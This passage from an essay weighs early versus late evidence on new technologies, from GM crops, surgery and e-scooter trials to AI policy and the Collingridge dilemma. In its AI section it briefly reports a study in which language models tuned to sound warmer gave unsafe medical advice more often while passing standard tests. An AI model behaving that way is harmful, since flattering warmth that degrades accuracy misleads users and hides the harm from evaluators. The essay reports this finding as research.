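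The study had limitations that adding more fields would not have fixed. Researchers measured the effects of a spraying regime, so farmers who sprayed later or less might have seen different results. They could not follow bird populations, because birds range over much more than half a field. They also could not observe what happens when every farm in a district switches. Small early studies of an app in a school have the same problem. Some people did not want the evidence at all. Greenpeace activists cut down a trial field in Norfolk in 1999, and a jury acquitted them the following year.

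American farmers adopted herbicide-tolerant soybeans without waiting for similar evaluations. According to the US Department of Agriculture, they planted them on 17% of the soybean area in 1997 and 81% in 2003. Pleasants and Oberhauser (2013), in *Milkweed loss in agricultural fields because of herbicide use*, estimated that the Midwest lost 58% of its milkweed, the plant on which monarch butterflies lay their eggs, between 1999 and 2010. The British evaluations had not studied milkweed, but they had shown how such a loss would happen before any British farmer was committed to the seed.

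### Randomising from the first patient

In 1966 the American physician Thomas Chalmers and two colleagues, Grace and Muench, reviewed 51 studies of the portacaval shunt, an operation that reroutes blood around a diseased liver. Of the 32 studies with no control group, 24 were markedly enthusiastic about the operation, compared with none of the four randomised trials. In 1975 Chalmers advised fellow physicians to randomise from the very first patient.

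Uncontrolled studies are quick and come first, so they can convince surgeons that a new operation works before anyone proposes a trial.

An ethical trial requires equipoise, which means genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better. If each doctor had to be perfectly undecided, one patient's good result could end a trial. Benjamin Freedman, a Canadian bioethicist, argued in *Equipoise and the ethics of clinical research* (1987) that the test should be whether the expert community is divided. Under this test, a surgeon with a hunch may take part as long as other competent surgeons have the opposite hunch. This allows trials for longer, but it still rules them out once the profession makes up its mind, with or without good reasons.

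Scarcity sometimes makes it easier to justify a control group. After the Second World War, Britain had only enough streptomycin, the first antibiotic that worked against tuberculosis, for a small number of patients. The Medical Research Council randomly assigned 107 patients to streptomycin with bed rest or to bed rest alone. Because there was not enough for everyone, no one in the control group was denied a treatment they would otherwise have been sure to get. After six months, 4 of the 55 patients given streptomycin had died, against 14 of the other 52. But the six-month results were incomplete. The bacteria became resistant, and after five years 32 of the treated patients and 35 of the untreated patients had died.

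Keyhole gallbladder surgery was never scarce in that way. American surgeons began doing it in 1988, and by 1992 they used it for about four in five gallbladder removals.

Majeed and colleagues still managed a trial in Sheffield by comparing keyhole surgery with an open operation through a small cut, instead of asking patients to accept the old operation with its long cut. They randomised 200 people and put identical dressings on everyone so that neither patients nor nurses could tell which operation had been done. They reported in *The Lancet* in 1996 that keyhole surgery took longer, typically 65 minutes against 40, and did not get people home or back to work any sooner.

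Later trials found that keyhole surgery had a clear advantage over the traditional long cut, with patients spending about three fewer days in hospital. But surgeons had adopted it without first finding out whether a cheaper operation would do as well, and by 1996 most of them had bought the equipment and learned to use it.

A trial of 200 patients could provide little evidence about the most serious risk, bile duct injury. Surgeons at the time estimated that risk at about 1 in 200 with keyhole surgery and 1 or 2 in 1,000 with open surgery. Researchers would have needed about 6,000 patients in each group to detect a difference between 0.5% and 0.2%. Recruiting that many would have required randomising patients across many hospitals from the start.

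Another difficulty with Chalmers's advice is that a new operation keeps changing and surgeons keep getting better at it. Lilford, Braunholtz and colleagues (2000), in *Trials and fast changing technologies*, proposed "tracker trials" for this problem. Researchers would start randomising early, add improved versions of the technology, drop versions that did badly, and report results as they came in, whereas an ordinary trial fixes the treatments and the number of patients in advance. Researchers would update their estimates as the technology developed, and doctors could see when one version was doing better than the others.

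This answers the complaint that an early trial tests a prototype. But publishing results as they come in may sway doctors before the numbers are reliable, and then the randomising stops. Analysts would also have to separate improvements in the device from improvements in the surgeon's skill, which is hard when both happen in the same months.

RECOVERY, the British trial of covid-19 treatments, has been the closest thing to a large-scale tracker trial. It opened in March 2020, early in the first wave, and added and dropped drugs as it went. By June it had stopped testing hydroxychloroquine, which many hospitals around the world were then giving, because the drug did not improve survival. The same month it showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. RECOVERY had advantages that trials of surgery lack, because a tablet does not work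 better as the doctor gains practice, and a single national health service could offer the trial to patients in more than 170 hospitals.

### E-scooters inside trial areas

Britain allowed electric scooters on public roads only where somebody was studying them. The law treats an e-scooter as a motor vehicle, and riding a private one on a public road is an offence. In July 2020 the government exempted rental scooters in approved areas so that it could learn whether and how to legalise them.

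The rental e-scooter trials were to end in November 2021. The Department for Transport's *Rental e-scooter trials* (2025) lists five extensions, to March 2022, November 2022, May 2024, May 2026 and May 2028. The first reason given was a slow start during the pandemic, and the latest is a need to fill "evidence gaps" about safety and local conditions. If the trials run until May 2028, they will have lasted almost eight years instead of the planned 16 months.

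The Department for Transport's *National evaluation of e-scooter trials* (2022) covers 32 trials and 14.5 million journeys up to the end of 2021. After each ride, the rental app asked people how they would otherwise have travelled. In December 2021, 42% said they would have walked, 21% would have gone by car or taxi, 18% by public transport and 10% by bicycle, and 9% would not have travelled. In March, 51% had said they would have walked and 12% would have gone by car or taxi. The evaluators think the change may reflect the end of covid restrictions and the novelty wearing off. They also provisionally estimated 13 casualties per million miles, about three times the rate for bicycles, and warned that many riders were beginners.

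These figures depend on people's guesses about what they would have done. Only 13% of riders answered the question after a ride, and about 5% answered the longer survey. The evaluators could have had a proper control group, because the areas started at different times and most of England had no trial at all. But councils volunteered to take part, so the trial towns were not chosen at random, and the surveys covered people in trial areas. The Department for Transport's *Second national evaluation of the rental e-scooter trials* (2025), the plan for a follow-up, proposes estimating what would have happened without the trials only "if feasible". By then 18 trials were still running.

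Meanwhile, people bought their own e-scooters, which shops may legally sell even though hardly anyone may legally ride them. *Comparing police and hospital e-scooter casualty datasets* (2024), a report by PACTS, a parliamentary advisory council on transport safety, gives an estimated 1 million private scooters and about 23,000 for hire. The trials therefore covered about 2% of the scooters in the country. RCEM (2026), the professional college for emergency doctors, gives a more recent estimate of 1.2 million private scooters.

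Findings about the 2% of scooters that are rented don't carry over well to the rest. Rental scooters cannot go faster than 15.5 miles an hour, have lights, and require a driving licence, which keeps children off them. None of this holds for private scooters, and RCEM mentions some that police seized after owners had modified them to reach up to 90 miles an hour.

The trials could still have shown how much safer the rental scooters were if crash records had reliably included whether each scooter was rented or private. The police form for road accidents has no category for e-scooters, so officers describe them in a free-text box and often leave out who owned them. Police recorded 1,096 injured e-scooter riders in 2024, according to the official statistics in *Reported road casualties Great Britain* (2025). Of these, 656 were outside the trial areas and so must have been on private scooters.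 Of the 363 hurt in trial areas outside London, between 79 and 302 were on rental scooters.

Most e-scooter injuries never reach the police. RCEM cites PACTS research in which police had recorded under 10% of the e-scooter casualties who came to emergency departments. In London, the trial's publications relied on injuries reported by the rental companies until Transport for London's *London e-scooter trial safety factsheet phase 1* applied the method it uses for other vehicles. By adding just a tick-box to the accident form and a question at hospital reception, the government could have learned more about safety than it did from some of its extensions of the trials.

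Some of the missing evidence may come from abroad. Ireland made e-scooters legal on its roads in May 2024 for people aged 16 and over. RCEM reports that Dublin's specialist neurosurgical centre admitted one child with a brain injury from an e-scooter in the year before legalisation, and more than 25 between legalisation and December 2025. Sales may have been rising anyway, and one hospital's records are limited evidence, but such a large increase among children, whom the law forbids to ride, suggests that legalisation may lead to injuries beyond its intended users. Britain's trials could not have detected this because they excluded children.

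The second evaluation was due to report in 2026, but Lightwood (2026), in *Electric Scooters*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, now gives 2027. The trials are growing again in places. Musa (2026), in *London’s e-scooter trial progresses as UK legislation remains pending*, reports that Londoners made more than 340,000 trips in July, the highest monthly figure so far, and that nobody has died in a crash involving a rental scooter there since the scheme began in 2021. The July 2026 update to the official *E-scooter trials guidance for users* (2020) adds Brighton and Hove, Cornwall and Plymouth and removes Newcastle.

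No e-scooter law has followed the trials. The King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's bills for the year, did not mention e-scooters, according to Road Safety GB's *King's Speech 'leaves UK e-scooter industry in limbo once again'* (2026). An act passed in 2026 allows ministers to license shared schemes for small vehicles. In November the Department for Transport opened a consultation on how to use that power, *Shared cycle scheme licensing* (2026). It lists the e-scooter trials among the things the government learned from, but its proposals cover bicycles and electric bicycles.

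## Does early evidence stay true?

Early findings can go out of date quickly, as the answers of British e-scooter riders did within nine months. An early study may describe a product, a set of users and a way of using it that soon disappear. In that case, researchers who hurry to study a new technology give policymakers accurate but outdated evidence.

The political scientist Kevin Munger studies what he calls temporal validity, the degree to which a finding from one time still holds later. A finding can be correct when published and still mislead people a few years later. Effects can wear off, benefits can come late, the first users can differ from later ones, and a company can change its product.

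### Effects that fade

In 1995 and 1996, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave computers and Internet access to 93 families in Pittsburgh. Software recorded how much each person used the Internet, and participants answered surveys about their mood and social lives before they started and again in May 1997.

*Internet paradox* (1998), by Robert Kraut and colleagues, reported on 169 of these people. Those who used the Internet more talked less with their families, had shrinking social circles, and became lonelier and more depressed. The researchers called this a paradox because people mostly used the Internet to communicate. The findings made headlines across the country, according to *The Impact of Internet use*, an article about a later study.

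The team surveyed the families again in February 1998, two to three years after they went online. Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues (2001), in *Internet Evolution and Social Impact*, reported that heavy users remained more stressed but that the other effects had disappeared. Depression had risen with Internet use in the first 12 to 18 months but fell with use afterwards.

The first result may have been wrong from the start. Every family had the Internet, so the researchers could only compare heavier users with lighter ones. They adjusted for how lonely people were at the beginning, but someone who lost a friend during the study might have become lonelier and gone online more as a result.

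If the result was right at the time, there are two likely reasons it didn't last. People may have learned to use the Internet better, or the Internet may have become more useful as their friends joined it. The number of Americans with access at home more than quadrupled between 1995 and 1998. The researchers could not separate these explanations by following one group, because both changes would have affected the same people at the same time.

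They therefore recruited 446 people from households that had recently bought a computer or a television, and followed them for a year from February 1998. Heavier users in this group gained larger social circles and saw more of their friends and family, but they also became more stressed and knew less about local affairs. Because the two groups had similar results in 1998, Kiesler and colleagues suspect that the Internet itself had changed. However, the second group had fewer computer novices, so practice may also explain part of the difference.

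The average also hid opposite effects. Extraverts who used the Internet more became less lonely, while introverts who did so became lonelier. Kraut, Kiesler and colleagues call this a "rich get richer" pattern in *Internet Paradox Revisited* (2001). So the original worry may still have been justified for some people after it stopped being true on average.

The team had wanted to run a randomised experiment on the second group, so they offered free Internet service to half of the households that had bought computers. Six months later, 94% of the households offered free service were online, but so were 84% of the control group. The two groups were now too alike for a useful comparison, so the researchers gave up on the experiment.

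The researchers could easily have run the trial a few years earlier, when most families had no Internet at home. But a trial in 1995 would have measured effects that had mostly disappeared by 1998. Control groups are easiest to find when a technology is new, which is also when its effects are most likely to be temporary.

### Benefits that come late

Early studies can also make a technology look less useful than it will become. In 1990, when economists could not find the benefits of computers in the productivity statistics, the economic historian Paul David compared the computer with the dynamo, an electric generator. New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient, according to History News Network's *It took decades for the economic impact of electricity to become clear*.

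David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, report that for about three decades American manufacturing output grew less than 1% a year faster than the labour and capital that went into it. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew more than 5% a year faster, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries.

A steam-powered factory had one engine, which turned long shafts that drove the machines through belts. When owners first bought electric motors, they often kept the shafts and used each motor to turn one section. They gained much more when they gave every machine its own motor, because they could then remove the shafts, put up lighter single-storey buildings, arrange the machines in the order of the work and stop one department without stopping the rest. But replacing a factory that still worked was rarely worthwhile, so most owners waited until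 electricity was cheap and they had money for new buildings. A researcher who measured electrified factories in 1905 would mostly have been studying old factories with new motors.

The delay may have been shorter than David thought. In *Powering Up Productivity*, Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020) compared counties within 70 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant with counties farther away, because early power companies could not cheaply send electricity over long distances. Within each group, they compared industries that used a lot of power with industries that used little. Near the plants, the industries that used a lot of power were already pulling ahead by 1900. When the researchers ignored location and compared only industries, they found the same long delay as earlier writers.

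So in 1900 a researcher with the right comparison could probably have found the benefits that national figures did not show, but could not have known when the rest of the country would get cheap power. No study of motors could have predicted the other cause that David and Wright identify. Mass immigration from Europe ended, and industrial wages rose 50 to 70% relative to prices in about a decade, which changed how firms hired and used workers.

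David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, says changes on this scale typically take decades. He says early enthusiasts overlook the obstacles, and disappointed observers then wrongly dismiss the technology. American productivity growth did pick up in the late 1990s, as he had hoped. But people can use his argument to excuse any disappointing result, since a useless technology also shows no benefits at first. David accepts that the gains are not guaranteed. His argument is most convincing when someone can name the investment that is still missing, as he could with factory buildings. The same difficulty affects ride-hailing, which still lacks long-run evidence on car ownership.

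### Unusual first users

The energy company Opower sent American households letters comparing their electricity use with their neighbours'. Researchers tested the letters in randomised trials, the first ten of which covered 508,000 households. In 2015 the economist Hunt Allcott used those ten to predict the effect in places that adopted the letters later. His predictions were too optimistic. Munger (2019), in *Knowledge Decays*, notes that they were off by about ten times the standard error, the usual measure of statistical uncertainty.

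The first ten places were not typical. Electricity companies in areas with many environmentalists signed up sooner, and their customers responded more. Companies also started with the households that used the most electricity. The early trials were large, randomised and repeated, but they did not show which companies and households would join next. Munger, in *Against Replication*, adds that the places where experiments are easiest to run differ from other places for that very reason.

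Researchers can correct for some of this if they know how the effect differs between groups of users. Suppose an app improves well-being by 0.3 standard deviations among students and 0.1 among working adults. If 80% of the first users are students, the average effect is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.26. If students later make up only 25% of users, researchers can recalculate the average as 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.15 without a new study.

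Researchers cannot calculate the average effect on later users from the early study alone if it left some of those groups out. Suppose the study included no retired people, and that later 15% of users are students, 45% are working adults and 40% are retired. The students and working adults contribute 0.09 to the average, and the retired contribute 0.4 times an effect nobody has measured. If that effect could be anything from −0.3 to 0.3, the average could be anything from −0.03 to 0.21.

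### A product that keeps changing

Munger's main argument is that time creates this gap for every study, because the future contains things that did not exist when researchers collected their data. His example is government censorship. Every study of censorship before the mid-2000s came from a world without smartphones. During the Arab Spring, the uprisings that began in late 2010, enough people had phones with cameras that censorship no longer worked as it had, which nobody could have worked out by reanalysing the older data.

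The work researchers have to do depends on what changes. If neither the population nor the technology's effect on each kind of person ever changed, one good study would settle the question. If effects change, researchers have to repeat the study. If the population changes too, they have to survey the same group of people repeatedly, called a panel, and keep adding new kinds of people to it. Munger thinks social scientists have always been in this last position, but that most things used to change slowly enough for them to ignore it.

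Evidence about online platforms can go out of date before it is published, because a researcher needs years to win a grant, run a field experiment, analyse it and get it through peer review. An experiment on X's ranked and chronological feeds ran in 2023 and was published in 2026. Randomisation makes such an experiment a reliable guide to the platform as it was, but not to the effects of anything the company has changed since. Other researchers cannot repeat it exactly either, because the old version of the platform is gone. Similarly, a result on AI tools for programmers from METR, a group that evaluates AI, has already changed.

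Evidence from a single year can also mislead when nothing has changed permanently. Munger cites research on several well-known studies of farming and development whose data came from unusually rainy years, which made the effects look larger than they would be in a typical year.

*Gnostic notes on temporal validity* (2024), a reply to Munger, argues that he is too pessimistic about social science in practice, because researchers can also rely on knowledge of how things work. For example, we expect a light switch to work tomorrow because we understand the switch. This is a good reply when people understand the mechanism and nobody is changing it. It helps less with a feed-ranking algorithm, whose owner changes it regularly and may not publish the changes.

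Munger has since described the problem as the ratio of an experiment's speed to the speed of what it studies, according to a discussion in the psychologist Mark Rubin's newsletter. By that standard, a one-year study of an app may be slow, even though a five-year study of factory motors was quick.

### Starting again with each medium

Munger thinks old findings often cannot carry over to new conditions. The psychologist Amy Orben makes a different complaint, which is that researchers seldom try to carry them over. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, describes a cycle named after Sisyphus, whom the Greek gods condemned to push the same boulder up a hill for ever. It has four stages:

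1. A new technology becomes popular, and people worry about what it does to children.
2. Politicians take up the worry and ask scientists for answers.
3. Scientists start from scratch, because they have no theory that connects the new technology with older ones.
4. Before they have useful answers, another technology arrives and everyone moves on to that.

American households owned 1.5 million radios in 1923 and 44 million in 1940. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston concluded that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comics for delinquency, and his work helped bring in legal restrictions on comics. Researchers later asked similar questions about television, video games and social media.

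According to Orben, research on each new technology also develops in the same way. Researchers first ask what the technology does to children in general, then which children it affects, and then which uses matter. The Internet studies in Pittsburgh followed this path, looking at average loneliness in 1998 and comparing extraverts with introverts three years later. If researchers began with the later questions, they would save several years on each technology.

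Orben says that evidence did not settle the earlier debates and that people turned to something newer, so these examples do not show that the worries were groundless. Television had lasting effects, for instance on voter turnout, but economists measured them only decades after the panic. A worry may have been forgotten because it was mistaken or because researchers stopped studying it.

In *From Social Media to Artificial Intelligence*, Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025) want to avoid repeating the cycle. They fear missing "a rapidly closing window" to learn how AI affects children, and cite a survey in which four in five British teenagers already used generative AI. To learn from social media research, they examined 25 widely discussed reviews of it. They describe faults such as relying on people's own estimates of their screen time, asking outdated survey questions, and sampling mostly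 from rich countries. Only four of the 12 systematic reviews used their ratings of study quality in the main findings, and two of the reviews found that effects became smaller or more consistent as quality improved.

Weak evidence can also remain in use. Mansfield and colleagues note that in 2016 American paediatricians revised a two-hour daily limit on screen time because it lacked evidence, but the World Health Organization adopted a similar limit three years later.

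They propose a shared collection of measures, an agreed classification of harms, and continually updated reviews. They would also add questions about AI to long-running surveys of children that already record mental health, and let users donate the data that companies hold about them. Shared measures would address Orben's complaint by letting researchers compare one technology with the next. Adding to existing surveys is probably the best of these ideas for AI, because those surveys also have baseline data from before children began using it.

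Mansfield and colleagues' proposed order of work is harder to defend. They want researchers to begin with interviews and observation, to find out how children use AI, and run large experiments later. This would stop researchers from testing something as vague as "screen time" again. But with every month of preparation, fewer people who don't use AI remain to serve as a control group. Researchers could start small trials of particular uses, such as a homework tutor, while the interviews continue.

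### What outlives the estimates

Early work can remain useful even when its estimates no longer hold. Because the Pittsburgh team could ask the same people the same questions again, they discovered that their first result had not lasted. If they had started in 1998, they would have found few harms and missed the bad first year.

Old records can also answer questions that nobody had in mind when they were made. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) studies the effects of electrification using reports that North Carolina's labour department published between 1905 and 1926. Most factory-level records from the American manufacturing census of that period no longer exist. Munger gives the example of the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation that began asking about social media before its importance to politics was obvious. Political scientists have cited those surveys thousands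 of times, and they could not collect the same information today.

Munger therefore wants researchers to do more description, such as counting who uses what, and how. Description is cheaper than an experiment and easier to keep up to date, but it can't replace experiments, since counts don't show what the technology caused. A regular survey can still show when a platform or its users have changed so much that someone should repeat an old experiment.

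Repeated measurement has its own limits. A panel loses people over time, and its results may change because of the users, the product or outside events. Researchers can separate some of these causes by starting a new panel every year or two. For example, they can compare people in their first year online in 1995 with people in their first year online in 1998, who have equal experience of a different Internet. This costs far more than one study, and somebody has to commit the money before knowing whether the technology will matter.

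These replies justify collecting data early. They are a weaker defence of early conclusions, because a policymaker usually wants to know what the technology will do over the next ten years rather than what it did to its first users. How much weight an early conclusion deserves depends on the kind of finding. The table compares some early findings with what researchers learned later.

| Early finding | Later evidence |
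|---|---|
| Heavy Internet users became lonelier and more depressed (1995–97) | Mostly gone among the same people by 1998 |
| Heavy Internet users became more stressed (1995–97) | Still true in 1998 and in a second group |
| Electricity did little for national factory productivity (around 1900) | Rapid growth in the 1920s |
| Streptomycin cut deaths from tuberculosis over six months | Little difference after five years |
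| Modified maize left more weeds for wildlife than conventional maize (2000–02) | Estimated advantage about a third smaller without the herbicides that Europe was withdrawing |
| Modified beet and rape left fewer weeds for insects (2000–02) | Consistent with the later loss of milkweed in the American Midwest |
| Twitter's ranking favoured right-wing parties' tweets (2020) | A similar tilt in 2023 and 2026 |

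The findings about weeds in beet and oilseed rape lasted because herbicides kept killing plants in the same way. The tilt on Twitter lasted too, though nobody knows why. The findings that stopped holding were mostly overall averages, such as the effect on mood or on a country's productivity, which depend on many things that people later change. The maize result weakened because the alternative changed, not the modified crop. The streptomycin result changed because bacteria became resistant, so findings based on a biological mechanism can also stop holding.

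Seven findings are too few to establish a rule, and they are not a random sample. We know about them because somebody revisited them, and researchers are more likely to revisit a famous or disputed result. David chose electricity because it supported his argument about computers. Most early studies never get a follow-up, so nobody knows how many of their findings still hold. To find out, researchers would have to list the early studies of several technologies without regard to their results, and then repeat them.

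## Should rules wait for evidence?

Early findings go out of date, and late ones arrive after people have built habits and businesses around a technology, so good evidence seldom exists when a rule would be easiest to make. One response is to wait for evidence, but people use that phrase both for holding a technology back until researchers know more and for allowing it in the meantime. Britain kept genetically modified crops off the market until its field trials had finished. Most American states could also have claimed to be waiting for evidence when they let ride-hailing spread and did nothing about its effect on traffic.

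### Decisions that cannot be undone

Economists analysed this kind of choice in the 1970s, using land as their example. A government that leaves a wild valley alone can still develop it later, but it can't bring the wilderness back after building there. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that leaving the valley alone has an extra value, which they called quasi-option value, if the government expects to learn more about what the wilderness is worth. This value exists even for a government that doesn't mind taking risks. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

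The reasoning also applies to permitting a technology. Suppose a new technology has a 0.6 chance of being good and a 0.4 chance of being bad. Society gains 5 in every period of use if it is good and loses 6 if it is bad. There are two periods, and nobody knows at the start which kind it is.

| What the government does | Period 1 | Period 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permits it for good | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
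| Waits one period while researchers study it, then permits it only if it is good | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Permits it now and withdraws it if it is bad | 0.6 | 3.0 | 3.6 |

Permitting the technology without knowing more is worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 6 = 0.6 a period on average, so it would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. If the government waits and the study shows whether the technology is good, it permits the technology only if it is good, which is worth 0.6 × 5 = 3.0 on average in the second period. Waiting gives up an average of 0.6 in the first period but avoids a 40% chance of being stuck with a loss of 6 in the second.

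Permitting the technology while keeping the power to withdraw it is better still, because people also get to use it in the first period. This assumes that use itself reveals the truth by the end of that period and that withdrawal costs nothing.

When the harm is milder, waiting is a mistake even if permission is permanent. If a bad technology does 3 units of harm a period instead of 6, permission is worth 1.8 a period and 3.6 in total, while waiting is still worth 3.0. The two options are equally good when the harm is 3.75 a period.

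Waiting is also worthwhile only if somebody learns something. If the study reveals nothing, the government knows no more in the second period than in the first, permits the technology anyway and gets 0.6 in total, half of what it would have got by permitting the technology at once. With these numbers, waiting beats permanent permission only if the study has a better than one-in-four chance of revealing the truth.

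Nobody knows the real probabilities. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this objection to estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence, because there are no past data to calibrate them. But a government doesn't always need an exact figure. In the example, waiting beats permanent permission whenever the chance that the technology is good is below about 71%, so people who put that chance at 40% and people who put it at 65% should still agree on what to do.

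Economists have argued for decades about how general Arrow and Fisher's result is. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) write in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that it holds if the choice is all-or-nothing, as in the table, or if benefits rise in proportion to the size of the investment. Others have found exceptions in more complicated cases, but Narain and colleagues think most of these exceptions are narrow. The result is only that someone who expects to learn more should commit less than someone who doesn't. It doesn't mean that a government should always wait, as the milder harm shows.

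### Studying first or learning from use

The best policy also depends on how people find out about harms. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled a society that learns about a technology's risks over time and concluded that it should adopt the technology gradually. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that some harms appear only when people use the technology. In his model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of potential users who have the technology, so a government that restricts adoption is less likely to discover harms.

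If the government can reverse adoption, it has a reason to speed it up. If it can't, an optimistic government should let fewer people start than it otherwise would, in case the technology turns out badly. A pessimistic government that would have refused may want to let some people start, to learn from the results.

The numbers in the table can also be used for a case where people learn about the technology only from its use, and those who start using it can't be made to stop. Letting everyone have it at once is then worth 1.2, and letting nobody have it in the first period is worth 0.6. The best first step is to let about 62% of potential users have it, which is worth about 1.5.

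Whether a government does better with a small trial than a full release depends on the harm. Suppose a bad technology causes 10 units of harm per period, a full release loses 1 on average in the first period, and the government can withdraw the technology. If a trial with a tenth of the users reveals whether the technology is bad, it loses only 0.1 and is worth 2.9 overall, against 2.0 for a full release. Under Gans's assumption, though, the trial has only a one-in-ten chance of exposing a bad technology. Even if it found no harm, the government would not be confident enough to permit the technology, so the trial would be a waste.

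A small trial is a much better choice for a common harm, but a rare harm will show up only with many users and good monitoring. Neither approach suits a harm so severe that society could not recover from the first case. Gans mainly discusses job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, not catastrophes.

### Collingridge's remedy

The table leaves out what Collingridge called the control cost, the cost of withdrawing a bad technology. If this cost is *c*, permitting the technology while keeping the power to withdraw it is worth 3.6 − 0.4*c*, because the government bears the cost only in the 40% of cases where the technology is bad. If *c* is 1.5, this option is no better than waiting for a study. If *c* is 6, withdrawing the technology is as bad as tolerating the harm, and the option's value falls to 1.2, the same as permitting the technology permanently.

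Collingridge wanted societies to choose technologies whose mistakes they could find quickly and fix cheaply, because he did not think better prediction would solve his dilemma. Genus and Stirling distinguish two qualities that he valued. A technology is corrigible if people can easily correct specific errors, and controllable if society can change the technology's whole direction in good time and at a reasonable cost.

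Collingridge advised that if nobody knows what a mistake would cost to correct, people should choose the option with low fixed costs, so that less money is lost if it fails. He preferred many small units to a few large ones that depend on specialised infrastructure. He also advised keeping several technical options available and not using subsidies or tax breaks to favour one of them. He accepted that this would sacrifice some economies of scale. He wanted people to keep checking technologies that were already entrenched, though he gave little guidance on who should have a say.

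This advice fits power stations better than social media. A company can change a feed-ranking algorithm in an afternoon, so the product itself is very easy to correct. But in the experiment on X, people who stopped using the ranked feed kept the views that they shared with its other users. If ranking caused those views, they could persist even after the company reversed its decision. Regulators who want to know how hard a technology is to control therefore have to study what happens to people after they stop using it.

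### The evidence dilemma

Bengio (2025) led 96 experts in reviewing the risks of AI for 30 countries and several international organisations. Their *International AI Safety Report* describes an evidence dilemma, a modern version of Collingridge's problem. Measures taken on limited evidence might prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence might leave society unprepared or make it impossible to reduce the harm.

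Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn instead, in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, that early action can lead to "entrenching ineffective interventions". This describes the danger better, because an unnecessary rule does little lasting damage if a legislature can easily repeal it. But rules can become as hard to change as technologies. California, for example, took seven years to drop its confidentiality rule for ride-hailing reports.

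The reports do not recommend policies, but the 2026 edition explains why evidence arrives slowly. Outsiders often don't know how systems performed in developers' internal tests, and laboratory tests miss some of what happens in real use. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of language models that developers had adjusted to sound warmer. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as the originals on standard tests.

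Findings like this support Gans's view that regulators have to learn partly from use. They also weaken the case for a moratorium meant only to allow more laboratory testing. A moratorium could still be worthwhile if it allowed time for other work, such as building systems to detect harm after release.

### What counts as evidence

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. He said the state's approach must be based on empirical evidence and science, and asked three academics to lead a report on what to do instead.

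Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, accept that policy should rest on evidence, and they count simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with past cases as evidence, along with harms that have already happened. They point out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage.

In one of their cases, the internet, Bommasani and colleagues conclude that policymakers missed an early chance to build in security. Researchers were writing about weak computer security by 1976, when the network served a small community whose members trusted one another. In 1988 a graduate student released a program meant to count the connected machines, and within a day it had compromised 5–10% of them. Officials prosecuted the student but left the underlying weaknesses in place, and these persisted as the network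 became commercial. The case is good evidence that early designs last, but it is less clear that legislators in 1988 could have written a rule that fixed the weaknesses without also restricting how the internet developed.

The California group recommends what it calls evidence-generating policy. This includes publishing information about AI systems, protecting employees who report problems, giving outside researchers access and collecting reports of harm. It also advises policymakers to focus on marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to what people already face from older tools such as search engines. Measuring marginal risk means estimating what would have happened without AI, which is as hard here as in any other counterfactual comparison. If policymakers had to measure it before they could require any data, they would lack the data they need to measure it.

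Bommasani and several others from the same group made a similar case in *Science* that summer, arguing that policy should help produce evidence as well as use it.

### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues had already criticised an earlier article by some of the same researchers, which said that governments should have strong evidence of the risks before adopting policies that commit them heavily. Casper and colleagues thought the article's proposed next steps, such as classifying risks, were too vague for anyone to know when they were complete. They also objected that five of its seventeen authors had industry affiliations that the article did not list.

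Casper and colleagues base their main argument on a distinction between two kinds of rule. Substantive rules, such as a ban on a food ingredient, limit what developers may do, while process rules, such as a requirement to print nutrition facts, limit how they do it. Casper and colleagues accept that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing evidence.

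They list 15 such measures, including registering large AI models with the government, commissioning outside risk assessments, reporting serious incidents, and monitoring how people use a system after its release. By their count, as of February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine, and Britain and the United States one each.

The distinction is useful because it separates two questions that people usually argue about as one. A government can demand data this year and wait for it before banning anything. But two of the paper's claims need more care.

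Casper and colleagues treat the cost of process rules as almost negligible. That may be true for a giant company that already does the paperwork, but it is less clear for a small one. Paperwork can also achieve very little, as California's ride-hailing reports did for years, so a process rule has to specify who will check the data and who may see them.

The measures would also leave out evidence of what would have happened without the technology, which is the hardest kind to recover later. Registration and incident reports can show what a developer knows and which harms people have noticed, but none of the 15 measures would require a company to keep a holdout group or stagger a launch. A legislature that wanted to know about social effects would need to add such a requirement before the launch.

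Critics also fear that process rules lead to heavier ones. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded people, which is the purpose of evidence. This reply addresses concerns about what the data would show, but it doesn't fully address a company's concern that regulators or litigants will misread its internal documents. Casper and colleagues themselves quote legal advice warning engineers against putting safety concerns in writing.

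### When calls for evidence serve to delay

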